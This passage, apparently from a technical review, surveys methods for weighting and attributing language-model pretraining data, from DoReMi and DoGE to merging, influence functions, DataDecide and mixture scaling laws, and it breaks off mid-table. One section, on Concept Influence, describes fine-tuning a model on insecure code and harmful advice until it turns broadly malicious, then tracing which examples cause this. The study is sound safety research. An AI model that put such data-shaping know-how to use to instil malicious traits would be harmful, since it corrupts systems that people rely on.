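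Here *α<sub>i</sub>* is the weight of domain *i*, *λ<sub>i</sub>* is its excess loss, and *η* sets how fast the weights change. If two domains start with equal weights and have excess losses of 0.3 and 0.1, then with *η* = 1 the new weights are 0.55 and 0.45. A small equal share added to every domain keeps any weight from reaching zero.

The proxy's next update counts errors on the first domain more heavily. The weights keep moving towards the domain where the proxy lags furthest behind, while training reduces that lag. Formally, this is a minimax problem, in which *θ* stands for the proxy's parameters and *ℓ<sub>i</sub>* for the loss on domain *i*:

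$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\alpha}\,\sum_i \alpha_i\left[\ell_i(\theta) - \ell_i^{\text{ref}}\right]$$

The reference model separates text that the proxy has not yet learned from text that no model could predict. A list of random serial numbers gives both models a high loss, so its excess loss is small. Xie and colleagues also tried using only the proxy's loss, which favours the hardest domains, and only the reference model's loss, which favours the easiest. Neither version beat the hand-set weights on any of the Pile's 22 domains.

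The full method did much better. With weights from models of 280 million parameters, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 26.6% on five tests, against 20.0% for one trained with the hand-set weights. It needed 75,000 steps to match the accuracy that the hand-weighted model reached after 200,000. Training the two small models took 8% as much computation as training the large one.

DoReMi raised the share of Pile-CC web pages from 11% to 61% and cut the share of arXiv papers from 10.5% to 0.4%. Loss still fell on all 22 domains, including those that lost most of their weight. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples of very predictable text and gains little from more examples of very unpredictable text, while text in between also improves performance on other domains. A low DoReMi weight means that the proxy model's loss on that domain was seldom much higher than the reference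 model's. It does not imply that the source has little value, since the method never compares a model trained with arXiv to one trained without it.

The weights also depended on the size of the proxy. With a proxy of one billion parameters, Pile-CC received only 12% and OpenWebText2, another web collection, received 33%. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 22.4% when trained on those weights, and 21.1% and 22.5% when trained on weights from proxies of 70 and 150 million parameters. All four sets of weights beat the hand-set ones, but the well-known gain of 6.5 points came from only one proxy size. The other three gave gains of 1.1 to 2.5 points.

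### DoGE

DoReMi cannot target a particular kind of text, and its result depends on the reference model. In *DoGE*, Fan, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2023) dropped the reference model and instead estimated which domains help the model learn the others.

Their answer uses gradients. The gradient of a loss is the list of its rates of change with respect to every parameter, and a training step moves the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction. If the gradients of two domains point the same way, a step that lowers the loss on one also lowers it on the other. The inner product, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, measures this agreement. DoGE scores each domain *j* by

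$$W_j = \nabla \ell_j \cdot \sum_i \nabla \ell_i$$

and raises the weights of high-scoring domains with the same kind of exponential rule as DoReMi. It too averages the weights over the whole run and uses the averages to train a larger model.

Suppose a model had only two parameters, with gradients of (2, 1) for web text, (1, 1) for books and (0, 2) for code. The gradients sum to (3, 4), and each domain's dot product with that sum gives scores of 10 for web text, 7 for books and 8 for code. If each domain's own gradient is left out of the sum, books score 5 and code scores 4, so training on books helps the other domains more than training on code does. Code still ranks higher overall because its own gradient is larger, which suggests that the model has more left to learn from it.

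The method assumes that whatever helps most in the next training step is also good for the whole run. Fan and colleagues tested it on SlimPajama, a deduplicated version of RedPajama with seven domains. They trained a proxy of 82 million parameters and used its weights for a model of 684 million:

| Weights | Average perplexity | Average accuracy on six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 16.53 | 50.6% |
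| DoReMi, 10,000 steps | 17.17 | 49.8% |
| DoReMi, 50,000 steps | 16.12 | 51.5% |
| DoGE, 10,000 steps | 15.81 | 52.3% |

To choose weights for a target outside the training mixture, DoGE replaces the sum in the formula with the gradient on the target text. The resulting weights were plausible. DoGE favoured StackExchange, which contains a lot of code, when the target was GitHub. It favoured French and Spanish for Catalan, and German for Dutch. When the target was C4, a model trained on the chosen domains, without any C4, reached a perplexity of 64.0, which was better than the 70.7 reached by a model trained on equal shares of all seven domains, including C4.

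### Later tests of the learned weights

Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models*, trained one-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of SlimPajama, using the weights that Fan and colleagues had published for DoGE and DoReMi. DoGE had the lowest average perplexity on the seven domains, at 8.07, followed by DoReMi at 8.16 and proportional sampling at 8.45. The order was reversed on ten tests, where proportional sampling averaged 37.0%, DoReMi 36.4% and DoGE 35.4%. The tokenizer and other settings differed from those in Fan and colleagues' study, so weights fitted to the new setup might have done better.

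The averaging explains part of the reversal. DoGE reduced the average loss over seven domains, an average that counts arXiv and GitHub as much as general web pages. Among models with 510 million parameters, lower loss on C4 went with higher test accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.77, but lower loss on arXiv went with slightly lower accuracy. The average loss predicted accuracy on these tests poorly.

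In *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026), Yuan, Lei and colleagues made a different criticism of DoReMi, that its weights oscillate violently during training. Pretraining usually passes over most text only once, so each update depends on a new, noisy sample, and the average of the weights takes a lot of data to settle. Fan and colleagues had already reported strong oscillations in 2023. They also found that DoReMi's average weights after 10,000 and 50,000 steps differed by 8 percentage points per domain, while DoGE's weights barely changed across three proxy sizes.

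Despite the oscillations, DoReMi's final mixture performed well in Yuan and colleagues' own tests. They trained billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens of the Pile. DoReMi averaged 47.9 on 13 benchmarks, close to RegMix at 48.2 and their own method at 48.5, and well above the hand-set weights at 45.8. When they restricted the data to GitHub and the Enron emails, DoReMi scored 38.2 and RegMix 33.2. The methods differed more clearly in computation. In the first test, Yuan and colleagues' method needed about one eighty-seventh as much as DoReMi. Their method estimates a probability distribution over mixtures instead of one set of weights, which smooths the changes.

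### Merging models instead of data

Ordinary ablation needs a separate training run for every combination of sources. If a developer could combine trained models instead of data, one run per source would be enough.

Na, Magnusson and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging*, tried to avoid retraining for every mixture by averaging parameters. They first trained a 130-million-parameter model on 42 billion tokens of Wikipedia and out-of-copyright books. They then continued training copies of it, each on a different part of a corpus, such as biology papers or Wikipedia articles about technology. To imitate a model trained on a mixture, they averaged the parameters of the copies trained on its parts, so a parameter equal to 0.4 in one of two copies and 0.6 in the other became 0.5.

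The estimates were checked by training further models on the combined data and comparing perplexities. For pairs of equal-sized parts, the perplexities of the merged and jointly trained models on outside text, including web pages and forum posts, had a correlation of 0.96 for academic papers and 0.99 for Wikipedia. On held-out text of the same kind as the training data, the correlations fell to 0.85 and 0.95. Averaging each copy's loss on its own kind of text predicted these results better than the merged models did.

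For accurate estimates, the models being merged had to receive similar amounts of training. Merging models trained on whole fields of very different sizes gave a correlation of only 0.79 on outside text. Dividing the fields into equal pieces, training a model on each piece, and averaging the models first within each field and then across fields raised the correlation to 0.98. Small merged models also predicted the results of jointly trained models with 1.1 billion parameters, with a correlation of 0.93.

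The savings grow quickly with the number of combinations. Comparing all 8,128 pairs of the 128 pieces by ordinary training would have taken about 81,000 processor-hours, whereas training one model on each piece takes about 640.

However, Na and colleagues always compared mixtures with the same number of parts, so they tested the effect of replacing one part with another, but not of only adding or removing one. They measured only perplexity and did not vary the proportions of a given pair.

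### Combining predictions

Merging relies on the shared first stage of training. Two networks trained from scratch can store the same ability in different parameters, so their average may be useless, as Belenki and colleagues confirmed in their own tests. They instead combined the models' predictions. They trained one "data expert" on each domain and gave every possible next token the probability

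$$P(\text{token}) = \sum_i w_i\, P_i(\text{token})$$

where *P<sub>i</sub>* is the prediction of the expert on domain *i* and *w<sub>i</sub>* the domain's share of the mixture. If a web expert gives the correct token a probability of 0.1 and a code expert gives it 0.5, the estimate for a mixture with 20% code is 0.18. Once the program has stored every expert's predictions on the test text, evaluating another mixture takes only simple arithmetic.

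With seven experts of 280 million parameters, the method ranked 48 other mixtures with a rank correlation of 0.91, but its predictions of average loss were less accurate than predicting the mean loss for every mixture. A model trained on both web pages and code can recognise a program from its first line and adjust its predictions, while the formula still gives the web expert 80% of the weight. Belenki and colleagues proved that, for ideal models, the right weights depend on the preceding text. Separate experts also miss anything a model could have learned about one domain from training on another.

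These errors are regular enough to correct. The team trained 18 more models on mixed data and fitted a regression to all 25 results, using the experts' estimates as well as the mixture weights. The rank correlation of a simple linear regression rose from 0.23 to 0.98, and its loss predictions became far more accurate.

The team's choice of optimisation target mattered more for the final model than the accuracy of the predictions. A billion-parameter model trained with mixture weights chosen for low average loss on the seven domains averaged 35.2% on the ten tests, below the result for proportional sampling. When the team also included loss on questions and answers from four other benchmarks in the target, the average rose to 38.3%.

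### DeMix and where merging fails

DeMix, a newer method, returns to averaging parameters but allows any proportions. In *Decouple Searching from Training* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the team trained a base model of 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of general text. They continued training a copy on each of seven datasets, with general text making up half of every copy's data. The imitation of a mixture is then a weighted average of the copies:

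$$\theta_{\text{mix}} \approx \sum_i w_i\, \theta_i$$

The method works if training on each dataset moves the parameters only a little from their shared starting point and the movements are additive. By the team's measure, the movements were about 10% of the size of the parameters.

In an unusually large check, the team trained 96 reference models on different mixtures for 50 billion tokens each. When each copy was trained on 30 billion tokens, the merged models' ranking of the 96 mixtures had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the reference models' ranking across general tests, code and mathematics. The procedure used the equivalent of 211 billion tokens of training. With a similar token budget, 112 ordinary proxies reached a correlation of only 0.53, and they needed 1,344 billion tokens to reach 0.82.

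The average combines very different results. The correlation was 0.98 for mathematics but 0.64 for general tests. Among the best quarter of the mixtures, the part of the ranking developers care most about, the correlation for general tests fell to zero, so developers could not use merging to pick the best of them for general ability. The compute-heavy swarm did no better there, with a correlation of 0.03.

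Merged models also matched the reference models' general performance but reached only 81% of their scores on code and 68% on mathematics. A copy merged with a weight of 0.2 contributes only a fifth of the change training made to its parameters, which may be too little to preserve a skill that took a lot of training to acquire. The mathematics results show that rankings can still be good despite such losses, but the difference between two merged models' scores does not reliably estimate a source's value in points.

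Removing the general text from the copies' training data lowered the average correlation from 0.79 to 0.65 in a comparison covering several training lengths. Copies that specialise too much may move too far apart for averaging them to work.

Li and colleagues then used merged models to choose a mixture for a new model. With 224 merged models, the new model ranked 24th on average among the 96 reference models, compared with 28th for the best mixture from RegMix and 37th for an equal split. With 448 merged models, the rank fell to 28th, which they attribute to fitting noise.

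Merging, like a swarm of short runs, can't measure the downside of repeating data, because each copy makes the same number of passes over its data regardless of the weight it later gets in the merge. Since all the copies start from a trained model, the results measure a source's value in continued training and may not apply when training from scratch.

### Influence functions

The methods so far work with whole domains. Data attribution can go down to a single document. Its classic tool, the influence function, estimates how the loss on some query would change if one training document counted slightly more:

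$$I(z, q) = \nabla L(q)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here *z* is the training document, *q* is the query, such as a test question with its correct answer, and *L* is the loss. If *I* is positive, giving the document more weight should lower the loss on the query. The gradient on the document gives the direction in which training on it would move the parameters, and the gradient on the query indicates whether that movement would help. The matrix *H* describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks movements that would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the data. Without the inverse, the formula is the inner product used in DoGE.

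For a model with 7 billion parameters, *H* would have 49 quintillion entries, so every practical method approximates it. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which large pretraining runs generally do not reach. It further assumes that the change in weight is small, which is not true when an entire source is deleted. Adding up the influences of all the source's documents ignores redundancy among them, just as adding up leave-one-out values does.

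### Tracing social reasoning in Olmo 3

Scores for individual documents are noisy. In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) averaged the scores over regions of the corpus to find broader patterns. They studied the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model.

The researchers sorted web pages and PDFs into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as news articles or question-and-answer forums, for 576 groups. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each group, for a total of 5.7 million. They used a method called TrackStar to compress the gradients so that they could compare every document with questions from four benchmarks. SocialIQA tests reasoning about social situations, ARC-Challenge tests scientific reasoning, and two parts of MMLU test knowledge of social science and STEM subjects.

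SocialIQA's pattern of influence had a correlation of at most 0.22 with those of the other three benchmarks, which resembled one another much more closely. Documents about literature and social life had a positive average influence on SocialIQA and a negative one on the other three. The most helpful formats for SocialIQA were customer support, FAQs, and question-and-answer forums, while technical documentation was the most helpful format for the others. The contrast between social and STEM subjects was sharper for reasoning than for knowledge.

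One odd group, literature in the format of customer support, had a large effect on these figures. It scored 16 standard deviations above the average for SocialIQA and well below average for both parts of MMLU. The squares of the standardised SocialIQA scores for all 576 groups sum to about 576, and this group contributes 16 squared, or 256, which is about 44% of the variation. Matlin and colleagues argue that the contrast does not depend on one group, and the positive average for social life supports this, but the low correlations would probably be higher without the group.

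The design limits what the results imply about source value. Because the team took equal samples from each group, the results measure the average influence of a document in the group, not the group's total contribution, which also depends on its size and how often its documents were repeated in training. The team also left out the separate collections of code, mathematical pages, arXiv papers and Wikipedia because the taxonomy is for web text, though these are obvious places to look for the origins of STEM reasoning.

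The team tested whether the influential documents mattered by using machine unlearning, further training designed to make a model forget chosen text while keeping its other abilities. For each topic, they made one copy of the model forget the most influential documents and another forget random documents from the same topic. If the scores were uninformative, both copies should lose about the same accuracy.

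Forgetting the influential documents did clearly more damage than forgetting random ones on SocialIQA. The evidence for this was weak on MMLU's STEM questions, and there was no significant difference on its social science questions. On ARC-Challenge, forgetting random documents was slightly more harmful. The method therefore passed on one of the four benchmarks. Even there, unlearning is an imperfect substitute for retraining, because making a trained model forget a document may cause damage that leaving the document out of training would not. The project still used about 37,000 processor-hours.

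### Shared words and Concept Influence

Influence functions also tend to favour documents that share words with the query. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) note in *Concept Influence* that a simple keyword search can rival sophisticated attribution methods at finding the source of a fact. Overlapping words may be a reasonable clue to where a model learned a country's capital, but they are a poor guide to the origin of flattery or malice, which can appear in any vocabulary. When they looked for training data behind a model's answer about violent revenge, ordinary influence functions pointed to text about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, because the query mentioned such things.

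Averaging over many documents, as Matlin and colleagues did, reduces random noise but may not remove this bias. SocialIQA consists of short questions about people, so question-and-answer pages could score high partly because they resemble those questions in form. The unlearning result makes it unlikely that form alone explains the scores.

Concept Influence estimates which training examples push a model towards a trait, whatever words the examples contain. Researchers can often find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the trait, for example by training a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to separate malicious answers from harmless ones. The method uses the gradient of the model's activity along that direction as its query, instead of the gradient of one answer.

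The team tested this by retraining, which is practical for fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four datasets that can make a model broadly malicious: harmful opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty mathematics. They then removed the examples with the highest or lowest influence scores, fine-tuned again, and had another model rate the answers for "evil". Training on all the insecure code gave an evil rating of about 1%, while training only on the most influential part raised it to around 10%.

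FAR.AI reports that Concept Influence consistently outperformed ordinary influence functions on these datasets. In the paper's abstract, Kowal and colleagues claim only that Concept Influence and approximations of it that need less compute performed comparably to ordinary influence functions. One approximation skips gradients and scores each example by how strongly it activates the chosen direction. It runs more than 20 times faster, but the approximations become less reliable when the training text differs greatly from the situation in which the behaviour appears.

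That is a serious limitation for pretraining, where a trait might come from novels, forum arguments or news reports that look nothing like an assistant's answers. The full gradient method handles such differences better, but Kowal and colleagues tested it only on later training, so it has not yet been shown to find the pretraining documents behind a trait.

### What each method can estimate

The methods differ in the size of the unit they can assess and in how a researcher specifies the behaviour of interest:

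| Method | A source | A document | A behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoReMi and DoGE | A recommended weight | No estimate | DoGE can aim at a sample of text; DoReMi cannot |
| Data experts | Predicted loss of any mixture of the sources | No estimate | Only through the loss on chosen text |
| Merged models | Predicted ranking of any mixture of the sources | No estimate | Any behaviour that a merged model can display |
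| Influence functions | Average influence of its documents | Effect of a small increase in weight | Through example answers |
| Concept Influence | Untested in pretraining | Estimated push towards a trait | Through an internal direction |

Merging comes closest to an ablation for decisions about a whole source. A developer can set the weight of that source's copy to zero, scale up the others and test the result, which approximates removing the source under a fixed token budget. The same copies could be merged to score every subset in a Shapley calculation, so each source would need only one continued training run after the shared first stage. The Shapley values would include all the errors of merging, including the lost points in mathematics and code.

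Attribution is more useful when nobody knows which source to suspect. A researcher can use it to search millions of documents for candidates, then remove those documents and train again, as Kowal and colleagues did for fine-tuning. Repeating a pretraining run is expensive, and only a few controlled pretraining experiments have tested how a chosen kind of text affects a particular behaviour.

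## Tests of whether small models predict large ones

Small-model ablations depend on the assumption that the better dataset for a small model is also the better one for a large model. Mao and Du call this rank preservation. In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe it as implicit in every method that applies the best mixture for a proxy directly to the target model.

The assumption is that small models rank datasets in the same order as large models, even if their scores differ. Suppose a large model would score 60% after training on dataset A and 61% after training on dataset B. If small models trained on A and B score 31% and 33%, their scores are almost 30 points too low but still rank B first. A forecast of 62% for A and 60.5% for B is within two points of the large model's scores but would lead to choosing the wrong dataset.

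Researchers used to support their methods by training one large model on the chosen data and showing that it did well, or by closely forecasting the scores of a few large models. Neither approach tests whether a rejected dataset would have done better, which requires training the larger model on the rejected datasets too.

### DataDecide

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models to test whether small models predict large ones. They used 25 corpora and 14 model sizes, from 4 million to one billion parameters, with three seeds for each combination. Every full run used 100 tokens per parameter, so the largest models saw 100 billion tokens. The experiments took about 820,000 processor-hours, which would cost about $1.6 million at the rate that Ettinger and colleagues used for Olmo 3.

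The corpora included web collections such as C4, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, several of them with different quality filters. Others were versions of Dolma, an open corpus of web text and other sources, with code, both mathematics and code, or Reddit discussions removed. Three more blended Dolma with DCLM in different proportions.

The team's main measure was decision accuracy, the share of all pairs of corpora for which the small models pick the right winner:

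$$\text{decision accuracy} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(A,B)\in P} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{sign}(\hat{y}_A - \hat{y}_B) = \text{sign}(y_A - y_B)\right]$$

*P* is the set of pairs of corpora, *ŷ* is the score that the small experiment predicts, and *y* is the average score of the three models with a billion parameters each on ten multiple-choice tests. The expression in brackets is 1 if the two signs agree and 0 otherwise. With 25 corpora there are 300 pairs, and guessing would get half of them right.

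Ranking the corpora by the scores of models with 150 million parameters gave a decision accuracy of about 80%, or about 60 wrong decisions out of 300. Training each of these models took about 2% of the computation needed for a billion-parameter model. Decision accuracy counts every pair equally, so it does not show how much worse the wrongly chosen corpora were. Most of the mistakes were probably between corpora of similar quality. Such mistakes may be more common in estimates of a single source's value, because removing Reddit from a large corpus is likely to make a smaller difference than replacing C4 with DCLM.

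Some of the errors come from chance. At one billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 percentage points for some corpora on most tests. With three runs per corpus, the difference between two such corpora on one test would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. Even the ranking of the large models is therefore uncertain when two corpora have similar scores.

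Decision accuracy rose steadily with each tenfold increase in computation. With the same amount of computation, a larger model stopped partway through training predicted the winners about as well as a smaller model trained to the end.

Comparing models of a single size cannot reveal that one corpus will overtake another as models grow. In principle, a developer could foresee this by training several sizes on each corpus and extrapolating the trend. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of doing so. Their standard version first predicts loss *L* from computation *C*, then accuracy from loss:

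$$L(C) = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}} + E \qquad\qquad \text{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}} + b$$

The first curve falls towards a minimum loss *E*. The second is S-shaped, because accuracy stays near chance until the loss is low enough and levels off near the top. The remaining letters are constants fitted separately to each corpus. None of the eight methods made better decisions than ranking models of a single size using the same amount of compute. Magnusson and colleagues infer that relatively few corpora really change rank between the small sizes and one billion parameters. The measured trends often crossed, but true crossings were hard to distinguish from noise.

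### Predictable and unpredictable tests

The computation needed for a good decision depends heavily on the test. ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, gave reliable rankings with a hundred-thousandth of the target model's computation. MMLU also needed little computation, while HellaSwag needed much larger experiments. The common-sense tests HellaSwag, SocialIQA and WinoGrande gave no useful signal until the models passed a certain size, after which the rankings improved steadily. On BoolQ, rankings were better than guessing only when they came from partly trained models of the target size.

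MMLU works well because its scores vary little between seeds, and ARC-Easy because the corpora produce widely different scores on it.

Changing how a test is scored can reduce noise or widen the measured differences between corpora. For example, a small model might give the correct answer a probability of 0.10 after training on one corpus and 0.20 after training on another, while giving a wrong answer 0.30 both times. Both models would be marked wrong under accuracy scoring, but the probability of the correct answer shows that the second corpus helped.

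At small sizes, this probability predicted the large models' accuracy at least as well as small-model accuracy did, and it did better on five of the ten tests. The improvement was greatest on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, where decisions based on small models' accuracy were close to guesswork but those based on probability were about 80% correct. With this scoring, MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and both programming tests were more than 80% predictable using 0.01% of the target's computation.

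The total probability of all the answer choices, right and wrong, worked about as well. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that this total measures how familiar a model is with the test's subject. A high probability may therefore reflect exposure to similar text more than an ability to choose correctly. This could explain why accuracy became the better predictor as the small models approached the target model's size.

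Mathematics was an exception, because neither scoring method predicted which corpora would make the larger model solve more problems. Small models did predict which corpora would make the larger model assign a higher probability to the correct solution more than 80% of the time. A billion-parameter model solves few of these problems, so its accuracy may be too noisy for any method to predict. Still, a small model can correctly predict the larger model's probabilities without predicting what the larger model can do.

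### The learning rate can reverse a ranking

Magnusson and colleagues set the learning rate by a formula based on model size and used the same rate for every corpus. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object that this comparison can favour one dataset. They argue that the better dataset is the one that gives the lower loss when each has its own best settings, because a company training a large model will usually adjust the settings to suit its data.

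To show the problem, they compared DCLM with a version that removed repetitive pages more strictly. For example, the stricter version dropped a page if repeated five-word sequences made up more than 8% of its characters, compared with 15% for the original. They trained models of 125 million parameters on each version at two similar learning rates that practitioners commonly choose, repeating each run with three seeds. The original DCLM had the lower loss and the higher average on five benchmarks at the lower rate, but the stricter version did better on both measures at the slightly higher rate.

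They explain the reversal with an approximation for a single training step. If *g* is the gradient on the training text and *g*<sub>val</sub> the gradient on the validation text, a step with learning rate *η* changes the validation loss by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta\,(g_{\text{val}} \cdot g) + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H g$$

The first term measures the benefit of moving in a useful direction, using the same inner product as DoGE. The second corrects for curvature, because a long step can overshoot. *H* is the same kind of matrix as in influence functions, but computed for the validation loss.

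Suppose dataset A has an inner product of 1 and a curvature *g*<sup>⊤</sup>*Hg* of 10, while dataset B has 0.8 and 4. At a learning rate of 0.05, a step on A lowers the loss by 0.0375 and a step on B by 0.035, so A looks better. At 0.1, A lowers it by 0.05 and B by 0.06, so B looks better, because doubling the learning rate doubles the inner-product term but quadruples the curvature term.

The remedy is to use a very low learning rate, which makes the squared term in the formula almost disappear. The ranking then depends on the direction of the gradients, which is more stable across model sizes. Wang and colleagues recommend rates one or two orders of magnitude below the usual ones. Training a finished model at such a rate would be far too slow, but the proxies only have to rank the datasets. They also proved, for a simplified kind of network, that if the network is wide enough and the rate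 is low enough, the datasets rank in the same order as they would with infinitely wide networks.

They tested this on 23 datasets:

- ten mixtures of the Pile's domains, six of which left out one domain
- three public web corpora
- six blends of web pages rated better and worse by a quality filter
- four versions of DCLM with stricter removal of repetitive pages

The proxies had 70 or 125 million parameters and the targets had 774 million or one billion. For every dataset, the team tuned the target's learning rate, batch size (the amount of text in each training step) and weight decay, which limits the growth of parameter values. The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

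The rank correlation between the proxies and the 774-million-parameter target was below 0.75 at standard learning rates, but above 0.92 for all three proxy designs at rates below 10<sup>−4</sup>. For a 125-million-parameter proxy and a billion-parameter target, the correlation exceeded 0.95. The paper's introduction gives the proxy's learning rate in that comparison as 10<sup>−5</sup>, but the figure caption gives 10<sup>−6</sup>. Both are within the recommended range and far below the standard rate of 3 × 10<sup>−4</sup>.

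Wang and colleagues also measured how much worse the target model's loss is when the proxy leads to the wrong choice of dataset. They selected the few datasets on which the proxy did best, trained tuned target models on those, and compared the lowest resulting loss with the lowest possible. When they used standard learning rates for the proxies and selected only a few datasets, the gap could be more than 0.25. It was consistently smaller with very low learning rates.

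The team says that a very low learning rate ranks datasets mainly by how closely their text resembles the validation text. Most of the evidence here is loss on the Pile, which was also the source of ten of the 23 datasets. The method also improved the rankings for nearly all of the individual domains and benchmarks, so resemblance to the Pile does not fully explain the improvement. But the choice of validation text matters a great deal. Among the six filtered blends, the one with the most low-rated text, half of the total, gave the best tuned loss on the Pile, and a developer who defines quality differently might not want that blend.

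The results are closer to DataDecide's than they seem. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a decision accuracy of 80% corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.8, only slightly above what Wang and colleagues found at standard rates. The main difference is what the small models had to predict. DataDecide is more relevant to a developer who will fix the training settings before choosing the data, and the test with tuned targets to one who will adapt the settings afterwards.

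### How small a proxy can be

A proxy's reliability depends on its size as well as its learning rate. In *Olmix*, Chen and colleagues trained proxies of 1, 15, 30 and 60 million parameters and billion-parameter targets on the same mixtures, then compared each proxy's average bits per byte with the target's.

The rank correlation was 0.73 with one million parameters and about 0.89 or higher from 15 million upwards. Increasing the size beyond 15 million helped little, and the 30-million-parameter size that the team adopted reached 0.896.

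This seems to conflict with RegMix, whose proxy models nominally had one million parameters and predicted the order of 64 larger models with a correlation of 0.97. Chen and colleagues found from RegMix's public code that the proxies were closer to 15 million parameters. The two studies therefore agree better than the reported model sizes suggest.

Olmix used bits per byte for both the small and the large models, so its correlations do not show how well a small model predicts a large model's accuracy. DataDecide's results for mathematics are a reason for caution. Li and colleagues warn that tiny proxies become inaccurate on difficult mathematics and programming because they have not trained enough to learn these skills. Li and colleagues note that many developers instead experiment on mid-sized models with a large token budget, which few academic groups can afford.

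Even with a good proxy, small improvements in method can disappear at the target size. Chen and colleagues compared fitting one function to the average score with fitting separate functions for mathematics, code and question answering. The separate functions predicted the small models' scores better and led to a better mixture at that size. But at one billion parameters, that mixture scored 0.777 bits per byte, slightly worse than the 0.774 for the single function's mixture. The team attributes this to noise in the transfer from small to large models.

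### Whether the best mixture stays best

Rankings can be mostly stable while the best mixture gradually changes. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *AutoScale*, argue that it does. They trained a model of 774 million parameters on seven sources and chose weights separately for budgets of 0.3 and 1.2 billion tokens. They then trained with each set of weights at both budgets. These are the resulting perplexities:

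| Weights | 0.3 billion tokens | 1.2 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 48.04 | 28.11 |
| RegMix, chosen for 0.3 billion | 46.56 | 27.86 |
| AutoScale's method, chosen for 0.3 billion | 46.13 | 27.09 |
| AutoScale's method, chosen for 1.2 billion | 46.31 | 26.97 |

Each set of AutoScale weights performed best at the budget it was meant for, but the margins were small. At 1.2 billion tokens, the weights chosen for the shorter run kept 89% of the improvement over uniform weights. RegMix's weights lost most of their advantage.

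Kang and colleagues explain the shift by supposing that each source reduces the loss independently and at its own rate:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_i \beta_i N_i^{-\gamma_i}$$

Here *N<sub>i</sub>* is the number of tokens from source *i*, and *β<sub>i</sub>* and *γ<sub>i</sub>* are constants. The benefit from a source with a high *γ* runs out quickly, so its share should fall as the budget grows.

For example, suppose *γ* is 1 for an encyclopedia and 0.5 for web text, and the best mixture for a two-billion-token run has one billion tokens of each. At the best mixture, an extra token must be worth the same from either source, so the best amount of encyclopedia text grows as the amount of web text to the power of 0.75. At 24 billion tokens, the best mixture has 8 billion from the encyclopedia and 16 billion from the web, so the encyclopedia's share falls from a half to a third.

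AutoScale finds the best mixtures at two small budgets and extrapolates to larger ones. In the example, the amount of encyclopedia text in the best mixture grew by a factor of 8 between the two budgets, and the amount of web text by a factor of 16. Applying the same factors again gives the predicted best mixture for a run of 320 billion tokens, with 64 billion from the encyclopedia and 256 billion from the web, so the encyclopedia's share falls to a fifth.

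In Kang and colleagues' experiments, the best mixture had large shares of Wikipedia and scientific papers at small token budgets, and more C4 and Common Crawl at larger ones. With weights extrapolated to three billion tokens, the model reached an average perplexity of 21.12, against 21.68 for DoReMi and 21.74 for RegMix. The shift toward C4 and Common Crawl does not depend on repeating data. Zhou and colleagues showed that repetition makes a small source lose value even faster. But Kang and colleagues changed only the length of training, so they did not test how the best mixture depends on model size.

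Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, tested both possibilities. Their simpler formula adds a term for the mixture to a standard scaling law:

$$L = E + \frac{1}{\sum_i C_i h_i^{\gamma_i}} + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *h<sub>i</sub>* is the share of source *i*, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. The mixture appears only in the second term, which contains neither *N* nor *D*, so the best mixture is the same at every scale. In the other formula, *A* and *B* also depend on the mixture, so the best mixture can change with scale.

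The Apple-led team of Shukor and colleagues fitted both formulas to language models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, then predicted the losses of models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The average errors were almost equal, 1.39% for the fixed-mixture formula and 1.30% for the more flexible one, and the fixed-mixture formula was more accurate on five of the seven sources. In separate experiments with text and images, the more flexible formula predicted that larger models should receive a greater share of plain text, but mixtures chosen with either formula performed about equally well. The team therefore considers the fixed mixture a strong and more practical choice.

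*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* supports the opposite view. Its formula divides a model's loss among several hidden skills:

$$L = C + \sum_i \frac{K_i}{s_i^{\alpha_i}\, M^{\beta_i}}$$

*M* is the model's size and *s<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the training text that teaches skill *i*. If every *β<sub>i</sub>* were the same, all skills would benefit equally from size. A larger model would then shrink every term in the sum by the same factor, and the best mixture would not change. Similarly, equal values of *γ* in AutoScale's formula would keep the best shares constant as the token budget changes. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much these rates differ between kinds of text, and whether the difference is large enough to matter.

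The researchers, based mainly at Tsinghua University, trained small, medium and large models on a mixture of mathematics and general knowledge. The loss on mathematics fell 2.4 times as much from small to large as it did from small to medium. For knowledge the ratio was 4.3, so knowledge continued to benefit more from extra size. The researchers' formula therefore gives larger models more knowledge text and less mathematics and code.

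They then used the formula to choose a midtraining mixture for a model with 55 billion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 1.2 billion. The largest model used to fit the formula had 7 billion parameters and used 150 million of them at a time. These are the weighted averages on seven tests:

| How the mixture was chosen | Average score |
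|---|---|
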